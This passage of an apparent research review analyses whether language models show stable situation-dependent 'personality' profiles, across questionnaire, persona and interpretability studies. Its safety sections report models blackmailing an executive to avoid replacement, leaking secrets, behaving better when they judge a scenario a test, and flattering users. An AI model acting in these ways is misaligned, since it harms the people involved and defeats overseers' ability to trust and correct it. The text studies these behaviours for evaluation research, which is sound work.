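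Some of the rewording also changed the task. One MBTI item asks whether the respondent prefers the word "determined" or "enthusiastic". A reworded version describes two people, one who prefers each word, and asks which one the respondent resembles more. A model with a steady preference between the words might still answer differently when asked to compare itself with other people.

### What models report and what they do

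Filling in a questionnaire is itself a situation, and it differs from most situations in which people use models. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared how 12 models described themselves with how they behaved in tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad cards lost them. Another tested whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping and how well the model judged its own accuracy. Each model went through everything 27 times, with three repetitions for each combination of three general instructions and three temperatures.

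Only about 24 percent of the links between a self-reported trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction expected from research on people, which is about the rate expected by chance. Among the individual models, only Qwen3-235B clearly did better than chance, with 82 percent of its links in the expected direction.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Based on research on people, we would expect extraverts to take more risks than introverts, which is a comparison between individuals. Han and colleagues analyzed each model separately, so they tested whether a model took more risks in the runs where it had rated itself slightly more extraverted. Suppose one model always rates its extraversion near 3 and turns over about 10 cards, while another rates itself near 4 and turns over about 20. The self-ratings predict which model takes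 more risks. But the variation within each model is mostly sampling noise, and noise in one conversation can't affect a separate one. If the questionnaires and tasks took place in separate conversations, even models with strong traits would score near 50 percent.

The study's persona experiment avoids this problem because the researchers changed the persona themselves. Models with an agreeable persona described themselves as much more agreeable, but the persona had little or no effect on whether they gave in to the user. A persona with strong self-control raised self-reported self-control without reliably changing the number of cards. This is reasonable evidence that models' descriptions of themselves differ from their behavior. But a kind person needn't abandon a moral judgment because someone disagrees, and people's questionnaire scores also predict their behavior only modestly.

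The researchers defined these situations by type of task, which makes them nominal. Several psychological features changed along with the task. In the questionnaire, the model describes itself and has no partner. In the card game it faces gains and losses, and in the dilemma it faces pressure to agree.

### Places and life events

*PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the kind of labels that Mischel and Shoda criticized. Its 12 conditions are six places, such as a bar, a campus and a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage, divorce and unemployment. It includes 39,240 records from four models and two agent systems, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. Each system answered a standard questionnaire on the five broad traits, then answered it again after a prompt describing where it was and what it was going through.

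Some of the reported changes were large. In the divorce condition, GPT-4o-mini scored about 10 points lower in extraversion and 12 points higher in neuroticism, on scales with a maximum of 60. But the prompt also told the model to immerse itself fully in the situation, and said that the place and event might influence its reactions. The model isn't getting divorced itself, so its answers describe an imagined person who is. We would expect such a person to be sadder and less outgoing, so a model that gave its usual answers would be portraying that person inaccurately.

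Each label also carried many psychological features. Divorce suggests loss, conflict and perhaps money trouble, and the study doesn't show which of these affected the answers. Each prompt named both a place and an event and included the model's earlier scores, which may have biased the new answers toward the old ones.

The human and model coefficients published by Yu and colleagues don't share a scale, so they can't support the paper's conclusions that models react less than people do to places and often far more than people do to life events. The human coefficients come from earlier studies of people who were actually in those places or lived through those events, while the model coefficients come from questionnaires taken moments apart.

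The table of life-event effects has a more serious problem. In the article's text, Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rises by more than 14 points in the divorce condition, but the table lists a slight decrease. Apart from rounding, all 30 Claude effects in the table equal the corresponding human effect multiplied by a fixed number for each trait, such as 1.4 for conscientiousness and 1.5 for neuroticism. The effects for GPT-OSS-120b follow the same pattern with different multipliers. Independent measurements would not match so exactly. The cause is unclear, but the figures are unsuitable for comparing models with people.

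The high reliability the researchers report also comes partly from their procedure. They automatically repeated any test whose runs didn't agree closely enough, which removes some of the inconsistency the benchmark is meant to measure.

### News articles, vlogs and the value of a life

The largest of these studies varied the type of document the model was writing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. A prompt told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or gave no document type (the "neutral" condition). The model then had to choose between two options, and could write up to about 500 words of reasoning first.

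In the first experiment, the models compared pairs of countries, judging which had better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture, which was more democratic, and which had the higher life expectancy. The researchers used 15 countries, repeated every question 20 times and presented each pair in both orders.

They then compared each model's choices between every pair of document types, separately for each question. Five models, six questions and ten pairs of document types make 300 comparisons, and 37 percent of them showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. The share was 40 percent for the four questions on matters of opinion and 31 percent for the two on democracy and life expectancy.

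Some of these changes were common to all five models. Each model ranked countries of the Global South higher in vlogs than it did on average, and countries of the Global North higher in the neutral condition. A shift that all the models share changes the average for the situation, so it doesn't show that the models lack lasting differences between them. It does show that a bias measured in the neutral condition may be larger or smaller in other situations.

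The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths prevented in different regions, animals saved, and events that would give an AI system more power. The researchers used a model's choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, which is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome over others. They fixed the utility of "no change" at zero. Dividing one outcome's utility by another's gives an exchange rate between them, for example between a human life and a million dollars.

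The broad order of the outcomes hardly depended on document type, with rankings from different types correlating .96 on average. Exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five document types was 2.47 times the lowest. For a human life measured in money, the highest rate was 1.89 times the lowest.

The ratio of 2.47 probably overstates the instability, because it compares the highest and lowest of five estimates. Even if the estimates scattered at random by 20 percent around one constant rate, the highest would typically be about 1.6 times the lowest. The ratios also become very large when an outcome's utility is close to zero. Between pairs of document types, the typical shift was a factor of 1.55. When one model, Qwen3-30B, chose without writing any reasoning, its median ratio fell from 2.33 to 1.36.

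Some of the changes in rank still matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in vlogs and for none in the other three conditions. A test that used only the neutral condition would have missed this.

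The number of significant differences between contexts depends on how noisy a model's choices are, as well as on how much they change. This complicates the comparison between models in Trhlik and colleagues' work, which suggests that more capable models are more sensitive to context. In the country experiment, 55 percent of the comparisons were significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25 percent for the small Llama 3.1-8B. In the experiment with 50 outcomes, 33 percent of Claude's changes were significant, compared with 12 percent of Llama's, even though Claude's rankings moved by an average of 2.6 places between document types and Llama's by 2.7. Claude's choices were less random, so its changes were easier to detect. This agrees with the questionnaire study's finding that larger models vary less from run to run.

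The document types are nominal situations, and the researchers point out that they differ in more than name. A news article is formal and addresses a broad public, a school essay addresses a teacher, and a vlog script is informal and requires the first person. Each type also suggests an author. A model writing a vlog may be predicting what a vlogger would say, in which case its choices partly reflect the imagined vlogger's preferences. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user wants.

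Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, also seems to be sensitive to context. Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card, which reported that the model's preferences shifted substantially depending on who was asking and how, although only in a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

### Do the models keep their rank order?

An exploratory part of the same study comes closest to Newcomb's question about the boys at camp. Nine models each wrote 500 texts per condition (essays, articles, posts and scripts) on 100 topics. Software then scored every text for the five broad traits and six emotions, so the researchers could rank the models in each condition and see how well the rankings agreed.

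They measured the agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. For $m$ conditions, it converts to the average rank correlation between two conditions:

$$\bar r = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

The average $W$ was .66, and with five conditions this gives an average correlation of about .58. The table below lists this correlation for seven of the 11 qualities, along with the shares of variance due to the model, the type of document and the interaction between them.

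| Quality of the text | Model | Document type | Interaction | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 65% | 5% | 29% | .69 |
| Conscientiousness | 50% | 31% | 19% | .78 |
| Extraversion | 50% | 34% | 16% | .51 |
| Neuroticism | 42% | 43% | 14% | .65 |
| Openness | 37% | 49% | 14% | .59 |
| Joy | 9% | 71% | 21% | .38 |
| Fear | 9% | 72% | 20% | .20 |

How agreeable a text sounded depended mostly on which model wrote it, while how joyful or fearful it sounded depended mostly on the type of document. Whether models are consistent therefore depends on which quality is measured.

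The correlations are much higher than the .14 Newcomb found for boys, but the comparison is unfair because each model's score averages 500 texts, and averaging raises correlations for people too.

The models also differed very little, with scores for any one of the five traits varying by at most 1.6 percentage points across all models and document types. Several of the nine models are versions of one another, so the sample is not very varied. The result hints that models may keep their rank order moderately well, but the evidence is weak because the measure barely distinguishes them.

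### Personas in different roles

When a prompt assigns a personality, researchers can treat the persona as the individual. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 hold short conversations in which one speaker was a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics store or a customer there. The prompt gave this speaker one strong trait or none, and an emotional style, a rational style or neither. The study included 20 conversations per combination in each language, for a total of 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the speaker's personality.

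The relative influence of persona and role depended heavily on the trait. For openness in the English conversations, the role accounted for about 42 percent of the variance in ratings, the trait prompt for 25 percent and their interaction for 12 percent. For neuroticism, the trait prompt alone accounted for 93 percent. In the salesperson role, all the personas except the neurotic one seemed rather similar. A salesperson can sound anxious while discussing a washing machine but has little occasion to show imagination by talking about art.

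"Salesperson" is a nominal label, but the role also came with a goal, a subject and a different partner. Some of its effect may therefore come from contact, meaning that the role limited what the speaker had a chance to do. The study can't show whether GPT-5.2 has a distinctive pattern, because no other model generated conversations. A model also produced the ratings. When a second model repeated the English ratings, the two sets correlated .90 for neuroticism but only .50 for agreeableness.

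Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave personas a high or low level of one trait and placed them in four conversations: making small talk, arguing with a seller over a refund, agreeing on which artworks to rescue from a burning museum, and comforting someone in distress. The study describes these situations in psychological terms as well as by label.

| Conversation | Main emotion | Main social goal | Cooperation |
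|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Joy | Getting acquainted | Medium to high |
| Refund dispute | Anger | Power | Low to medium |
| Museum fire | Neutral | Solving a problem together | High |
| Comforting | Sadness | Giving support | Very high |

A language model rated the conversations and could usually tell high from low personas. The difference was clearest in small talk and the museum task, and weaker in the refund dispute and the comforting conversation. Emotion, goal and cooperation changed together across the four conversations, so the results don't show which of them mattered. A refund dispute between two cheerful friends would separate the effect of anger from that of the conflict of interest.

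The situation had almost no effect on how often the personas used particular kinds of words. In all four conversations, positive emotion words made up about 10 percent of what highly agreeable personas said and about 5 percent of what disagreeable ones said. It is odd that agreeable personas used as many positive words in an angry dispute as in small talk, especially since the researchers found the overall tone of the disputes to be negative. The steady percentages could reflect a very consistent trait, but they may instead mean that the personas used a fixed vocabulary whatever was happening. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

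The researchers suggest that changes between conversations could reflect the flexibility people show, and they cite Fleeson's idea of a trait as a distribution of momentary states. This is possible, but a persona that behaved at random would also produce a distribution. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the same persona changes in the same way when the same conversations are repeated.

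### Changed meaning and changed wording

A writer who praises different things in a vlog and a news article isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the audience, tone and speaker have changed. If a model favors Peru in every vlog and Switzerland in every neutral prompt, it has a stable if-then profile, even though its preference looks unstable if you pool the two sets of responses.

Data from *LLMs Contain Multitudes* allow a rough check for one model, Llama 3.3-70B. The paper repeated the country experiment on this model with different wording for the prompts that set up each type of document. The table shows how strongly the model favored the Global North on matters of opinion, measured by how many places higher it ranked northern countries than southern ones on average.

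| | Neutral | News | Reddit | School | Vlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2.68 | 2.61 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 0.67 |
| New wording | 2.41 | 2.75 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 1.00 |

The two rows correlate at .98. The low score for vlogs accounts for much of that, but the correlation is still .77 without it. Rewording changed the scores by about 0.15 places on average, whereas scores varied over a range of two places across document types. So this model's leaning changed with the situation, and the pattern held when the wording changed.

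The profile is stable, but it may not be distinctive. All five models moved toward the Global South in vlogs, so much of the profile's shape could come from the situation. The summer camp study's method could test this if researchers reworded the prompts for all five models, subtracted the models' average for each type of document, and checked whether each model's remaining pattern recurred across wordings.

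Inconsistency across paraphrases is harder to excuse, because the question still means the same thing. If a model prefers Peru when asked which country has cooler people and Switzerland when asked where the people are cooler, nothing in the situation explains the change. Llama 3.3-70B was fairly consistent across paraphrases. Changing the wording made a significant difference to its choices in 3 of 30 comparisons, close to what chance would produce, while changing the type of document did so in 22 of 60. A second test, based on each country's rank, did find some effect of wording, with 9 percent of comparisons significant, compared with 36 percent for the type of document.

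GPT-4o's lower conscientiousness score on one version of the questionnaire recurred across 100 runs, so it is in a sense a stable response to that version. A defender of model traits could therefore call the wording a feature of the situation. But a claimed disposition should also predict behavior elsewhere, and nobody has shown that this response does. Until someone shows this, it is safer to treat the response as a fault in the measurement.

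## Which features of a situation matter to a language model?

A researcher can test whether a feature is active for a language model by changing only that feature in the prompt. Few studies have done this. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses "behavioural signatures" to mean the scores of nine models on seven psychological questionnaires. The scores depended on context, but this result doesn't show which features of the context mattered. The clearest evidence about particular features comes from research on AI safety.

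### A threat and a conflict of goals

In 2025, Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* study tested 16 models from several companies, including Anthropic's own Claude models. Each model played an assistant that read a fictional firm's email and could send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and, in some versions, that he planned to replace the model later that day. The researchers made ethical ways of stopping him look hopeless, for example by implying that the chief executive was out of reach. They counted how often each model tried to blackmail him.

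The researchers varied two features, the threat of replacement and goal conflict. They removed the threat by adding emails that clearly ruled out replacement, and created the conflict by instructing the model to serve American interests while the firm turned toward a global perspective. In a second scenario, at a military contractor, the harmful option was to leak confidential blueprints to a rival company. Each percentage below comes from 100 runs.

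| Model | Blackmail, threat only | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Leaking, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86% | 96% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 51% | 80% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 79% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 65% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 80% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 15% | 6% |
| Average of all 16 models | 33% | 62% | 60% |

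When the researchers removed both features, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. The features affected models differently. With the threat alone, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86 percent of runs and GPT-4.1 in none, but adding a goal conflict raised GPT-4.1's rate to 80 percent. Chance can't explain gaps of this size. Changing features within one office scenario therefore gave good evidence that a feature can be active for one model and not for another.

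Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 also reversed order when the temptation was to leak blueprints. Their pattern looks a little like Ann and Ben's, but the firm and the harmful act changed along with the goal conflict, so we can't attribute the reversal to the goal conflict.

The models also kept some of their rank order. Across all 16, the two sets of blackmail rates correlate .75, and blackmail under threat alone correlates .53 with leaking under goal conflict alone. Some models were therefore more prone to harmful acts in general, as a broad trait would predict. But averaging over 100 runs raises these correlations, and several of the models are closely related.

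The study is most convincing in showing that behavior shifts when only the feature changes, although the goal-conflict version also gave the replacement system opposing goals. It is less convincing on fixing the situations in advance, because the researchers had repeatedly adjusted their prompts to make two of the models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, behave badly. The other 14 models are a fairer test, because nobody had tuned the scenarios to them.

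"Goal conflict" may also be too broad a feature. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the leaking scenario, its rate of leaking ranged from 2 percent when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84 percent when the goal was individual autonomy. A profile that recorded only whether a goal conflict existed would hide these differences.

Researchers would need to repeat the same combinations of threat and conflict in new settings to find out whether the profiles hold there. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) adds case studies of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers. These widen the range of known failures, but researchers can't tell from such different cases whether one feature has the same effect in all of them.

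### Does the model treat the situation as real?

Anthropic's researchers also studied construal. They added a notice to the threat scenario saying that the model was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to decide which before acting. They ran Claude Opus 4 through this version 500 times.

| What Claude Opus 4 wrote | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
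| This is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

The prompt was identical in all 500 runs, but the model blackmailed more than eight times as often in runs where it had written that the situation was real. Similarly, the adolescent in Mischel and Shoda's example reacts to spilled milk differently depending on whether he takes the spill as teasing.

The comparison is weaker than an experiment because the researchers didn't assign how the model interpreted the situation. A chance difference early in a run could have affected both what the model wrote about the situation and what it did next. In Downey and Feldman's study of rejection, by contrast, the experimenters decided which students would hear a reason that sounded like rejection.

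The notice itself also seems to have changed behavior. Even if every run without a conclusion had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been only about 30 percent, compared with at least 86 percent when nobody raised the question. Asking whether a situation is real is therefore not a neutral way to measure how a model construes it.

A model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its behavior, as Anthropic acknowledges, and this problem is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who want to know how such a model interprets a situation will have to rely more on its internal activity.

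A model can also look better than it is because it recognizes a test. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests because it recognized them as tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic had trained this model on scenarios much like the blackmail test, which is another possible reason. They found that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. On either explanation, a low rate of misbehavior on a familiar kind of test may be one point on a profile, and we can infer little from it about how often the model misbehaves overall.

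### Trait-related neurons and the topic of conversation

Mischel and Shoda explain stable profiles with a stable internal system, and researchers can examine a language model's internal system directly. The model's basic units, called neurons, become more or less active as it processes text. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons related to the five broad traits and checked whether they differed between situations. They call their method IRIS.

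They gave two small models opposite personas, such as an extravert and an introvert, and had them answer questions on 30 topics. For each neuron, trait and topic they calculated

$$\Delta P = P^{+} - P^{-}$$

where $P^{+}$ is the share of the output, counted in words or pieces of words, during which the neuron is active under one persona, and $P^{-}$ is the share under the opposite persona. A neuron counted as trait-related for that topic if the two shares differed by more than 10 percentage points.

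The sets of trait-related neurons differed between topics. When Wei and colleagues compressed the activity patterns into a map, the most distant topics for one trait were about as far apart as two different traits. They also compared four topics, with 1,200 questions on each, and found that questions on the same topic produced similar patterns. They conclude that models have stable links between situation and behavior, much as people do.

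But the clusters may reflect only subject matter. Subtracting $P^{-}$ from $P^{+}$ helps remove subject matter when choosing the neurons, but the maps use the neurons' raw activity. Suppose a neuron is active during 60 percent of an extravert's text about sports and 45 percent of an introvert's, and during 40 and 25 percent of their text about finance. The difference between the personas is 15 points for both topics. The map would still separate sports from finance, because the neuron is more active overall in text about sports.

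Repeating the analysis without personas would show how much of the clustering comes from subject matter. Shuffling the topic labels would also be a useful check, because the statistical method behind the clusters uses those labels to find the directions that best separate the topics.

The topics are also nominal situations. They come from an existing list that includes "sports and fitness" and "relationships and dating". The latter covers both a hopeful first date and a bitter breakup. Wei and colleagues accept that a fixed list of 30 topics may miss important differences.

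The IRIS steering experiment is a better test because it uses new questions. IRIS estimates which topics a question resembles, then strengthens the trait-related neurons found for those topics. A language model rated how strongly the resulting personas expressed the intended trait, using a scale from 2 to 10. IRIS averaged 9.59, compared with 9.43 for a similar method that ignores topics. On a more varied set of questions, IRIS scored 9.26 and the other method scored 9.09.

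These gains are small, and they may not come from recognizing the situation. For agreeableness questions in the first set, IRIS ranked the correct topic in its top two 6.1 percent of the time, while picking two of the 30 topics at random would succeed 6.7 percent of the time. The best result for any trait was 27.2 percent. IRIS fixes its categories in advance, as required, but it doesn't yet show stable responses to psychological features.

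### Opposite reactions to the same situation

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, controlled for subject matter by holding the situation fixed within each pair of short descriptions. They collected 500 pairs for each trait, with one reaction expressing the trait and the other its opposite. In an invented example, a colleague criticizes a report, and the writer either thanks the colleague or snaps. The situations came from a collection based on the Riverside Situational Q-Sort, the set of statements used to develop DIAMONDS.

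The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for components that were active for one kind of reaction but not its opposite. The component they chose for extraversion was active for 429 of the 500 extraverted reactions and 110 of the introverted ones. After they reworded the descriptions, the counts were 446 and 148, so the component wasn't just responding to particular words.

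Next, they pushed the model's internal activity toward or away from each component while it advised users in a separate set of situations. The table gives the share of valid answers in which the model chose an option expressing the trait.

| Trait | Pushed away | No change | Pushed toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .40 | .45 | .66 |
| Neuroticism | .10 | .21 | .44 |
| Agreeableness | .63 | .71 | .78 |
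| Conscientiousness | .83 | .87 | .90 |
| Openness | .52 | .52 | .54 |

For extraversion and neuroticism, the results are good evidence that an internal component can influence choices outside the situations researchers used to find it. The effect on openness was tiny, whereas asking the model to adopt an open or a closed persona produced shares of .62 and .40, respectively.

The experiment favors something like a broad trait, since the same component shifted the average choice across many situations. It doesn't rule out an if-then profile, because an average can shift when behavior changes a lot in a few situations and hardly at all in the rest. Zhang and colleagues could check this with their existing method by comparing, for example, situations with and without criticism. They studied only one model, so they can't show how models differ. Adding activity to a component shows what it can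 do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use.

The researchers then tried the same interventions on tests of social skills and report that the results match research on people. Pushing toward extraversion improved expressive skill but worsened the handling of details. These matches are weaker evidence, because the tests cover many skills and there is a lot of research on people, so someone who already knows the test results can often find a study that agrees with them. For example, pushing toward neuroticism improved the "capacity for social warmth", which is not an obvious prediction.

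### A stable level and a response to context

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, describe behavior as

$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$$

where $\tau$ is a person's stable level, $s(X)$ is the response to situation $X$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If everyone responds to $X$ in the same way, $s(X)$ is only a situation average. Harry and Feng therefore add an identity that the situation calls up, such as parent or employee, so that two people can respond differently to the same event.

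Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated 1,667 Reddit users, given only a broad, fixed persona for each. Differences between personas accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the simulated users' trait ratings, while differences between people accounted for about 1 percent in the real users' ratings. These results are about simulated people, so they don't directly concern a model's own traits.

The figure for real users is probably too low to describe people in general, since it comes from scoring three posts per user. Other research also finds that most of the variation in such behavior lies within persons, but the share between persons can be far above 1 percent, as in Bauditz and colleagues' data, where it was 48 percent for momentary extraversion. Even by that standard, the fixed personas changed too little from one situation to the next. The model expressed its behavior as ratings, so it may largely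 have repeated the persona description.

Harry and Feng also tried letting each context select an identity. This reduced the share between personas to an average of 28 percent, but no version captured how a particular user's reactions differed from those of similar users. The correlations averaged .03 or less across the five traits for every version, and the highest for any single trait was .06.

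They prove that fixed personas can't capture such differences if neither the persona description nor the choice of context contains information about those differences, because the output depends only on the description, the context and chance. If a prompt describes both Ann and Ben as fairly sharp-tongued, even a perfect model couldn't determine which of them is sharper with subordinates.

One remedy is to write the conditions into the prompt. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, built a three-step system based on CAPS. A model first turns a participant's profile into rules, such as cooperating less when betrayal is likely. It then generates a temporary state of mind for the current situation and uses it to choose a response. The system matched the results of two groups of classic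 experiments on people better than other kinds of prompt did. But the researchers supplied the CAPS structure, so the system's success doesn't show that models have such a structure of their own.

### What carries over from training

Training experiments provide another kind of evidence. If training a model to behave well in one situation also changes its behavior in a very different one, the two situations may share a feature that matters to the model.

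Kutasov and colleagues tested this with scenarios that give a model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it did so.

| Further training | Rate of harmful acts |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 3% |
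| Examples of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test, because in them the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, whereas in the test the model had to act. But training on them worked as well as training on a set of closely matched examples about 28 times as large. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misbehavior.

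This is the strongest evidence so far that a tendency can carry over to new nominal settings. The shared feature might be the chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, but the experiment doesn't isolate that feature. The quality of the reasoning mattered. When the researchers didn't rewrite the advice to fit Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19 percent.

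Some features that most people would ignore affected the models' behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in the research-sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, the model improved faster on the temptation tests when the researchers added descriptions of software tools to its training conversations, even though the tools were never useful there. Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted mostly of conversations without tools, so it may not have carried over to situations where tools were merely present.

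Lindsey, however, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern, but they also found that training on close copies of the test didn't improve behavior on separate checks, so the two accounts are compatible.

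Their findings on training documents are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and in others the benefits of the constitution documents survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after a model learned to reason and didn't extend to realistic conversations and tasks. Documents about aligned AIs made little difference there either. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so we can't say which of these explains the different results.

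Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same examples of good behavior. The models adopted different values in new situations. In CAPS terms, the documents may have changed how the models encoded the examples.

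Undesirable tendencies can also spread widely. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training models to make depressive or paranoid choices in ambiguous scenarios. The model trained on depressive choices also produced language about fatigue, failure and hopelessness in unrelated contexts. This looks more like a change in a broad trait than a new response to one feature of a situation.

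### Do human dimensions suit a model?

Language models learn from human writing, so the qualities people notice in situations are a sensible place to start. Zhang and colleagues used situations based on human descriptions to find useful components. DIAMONDS could describe parts of the blackmail scenario, where the model has a job to do (Duty) and faces a threat (Adversity).

However, people's ratings probably don't capture everything that matters to a model. Adding a list of unused tools or calling the AI "Alex" instead of "Claude" hardly changes a situation for a human reader, and could leave all eight DIAMONDS ratings the same. Yet both kinds of change affected how models behaved. Whether a situation is a test also matters. Raters might partly capture this under Deception, since a staged scenario deceives the model, but that scale would also cover an ordinary lie by a customer.

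Some of the dimensions may mean something different for a model. For example, one Negativity item is whether a situation could elicit stress. A rater can judge whether a prompt would be stressful for a person without assuming that the model feels anything, but the rating may not predict the model's behavior. Having the model rate the prompt brings back an old problem, because the ratings and the behavior would come from the same source.

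Having people or other models rate the prompts would be better. Researchers could then look for missing features by comparing prompts with similar ratings. They could also ask experienced users to describe a model, as the camp researchers did with children, and note phrases such as "when I tell it I'm in a hurry". Either method could suggest additions to DIAMONDS, such as whether tools are available or whether anyone will check the work. Each addition should be kept only if it improves predictions on new prompts.

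### Crossing features with settings

Suppose users complain about flattery from two models, M and N. A model flatters when it praises work that independent reviewers have judged poor. Researchers suspect that M flatters 70% of the time when the work is the user's own and 20% of the time when it is someone else's, and that N's rates are the reverse.

Ordinary requests could hide this, just as recording only places would have hidden how the two invented campers reacted to teasing and warnings. If users mostly ask about their own essays and other people's code, M will seem to have a weakness for essays and N for code, although neither responds to the type of work.

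To separate the feature from the setting, the researchers collect 50 poor essays, 50 poor programs and 50 poor business plans. They show each piece to each model twice, in separate conversations, changing only the sentence that says who wrote it. The table gives three possible results.

| Work | Profiles: M | Profiles: N | Broad trait: M | Broad trait: N | Neither: M | Neither: N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
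| User's essay | .70 | .20 | .70 | .20 | .70 | .20 |
| Someone else's essay | .20 | .70 | .70 | .20 | .20 | .70 |
| User's code | .70 | .20 | .70 | .20 | .20 | .70 |
| Someone else's code | .20 | .70 | .70 | .20 | .70 | .20 |
| User's business plan | .70 | .20 | .70 | .20 | .45 | .45 |
| Someone else's business plan | .20 | .70 | .70 | .20 | .45 | .45 |

For each type of work $s$, the researchers can measure how differently the two models respond to ownership:

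$$D_s = (M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}) - (N_{\text{own}} - N_{\text{other}})$$

If the models have the suspected if-then profiles, $D_s$ will be (.7 − .2) − (.2 − .7) = 1.0 for essays, code and business plans. Both models' overall rates will be .45, so comparing their average flattery would show no difference. If M instead has a stronger broad tendency to flatter, $D_s$ will be 0 for all three and M's overall rate will be .5 higher than N's. With 50 pieces of each type, the standard error of $D_s$ is about .12 for rates like these, so the researchers could easily tell the two results apart.

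In the "neither" columns, $D_s$ is 1.0 for essays, −1.0 for code and 0 for business plans. Testing only essays would have suggested a profile that doesn't hold for code or business plans. The models might still have narrower habits tied to each type of work, but the researchers would need new essays and programs to test for them.

Both models might also flatter at .7 for the user's own work and .2 for other people's. Ownership would then be an active feature for both, but it wouldn't distinguish them.

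The researchers should write down their prediction for business plans after seeing the results for essays and code but before running the plans. If the profiles are real, predictions of .7 and .2 will be nearly right, while predicting each model's average of .45 will be off by .25 for every rate. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with several wordings of the sentence about ownership, and make the prompts resemble ordinary requests so that the models are less likely to treat them as tests.

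Even a clear result would leave some doubt about which feature M responds to. "I wrote this" identifies the author, but it may also suggest that the user hopes for praise. The researchers could add a version in which the user says they wrote the work and asks for harsh criticism. If M's rate stays near .7, ownership itself probably matters. If it falls to .2, M is more likely responding to what the user seems to want, and the researchers should test that feature next.
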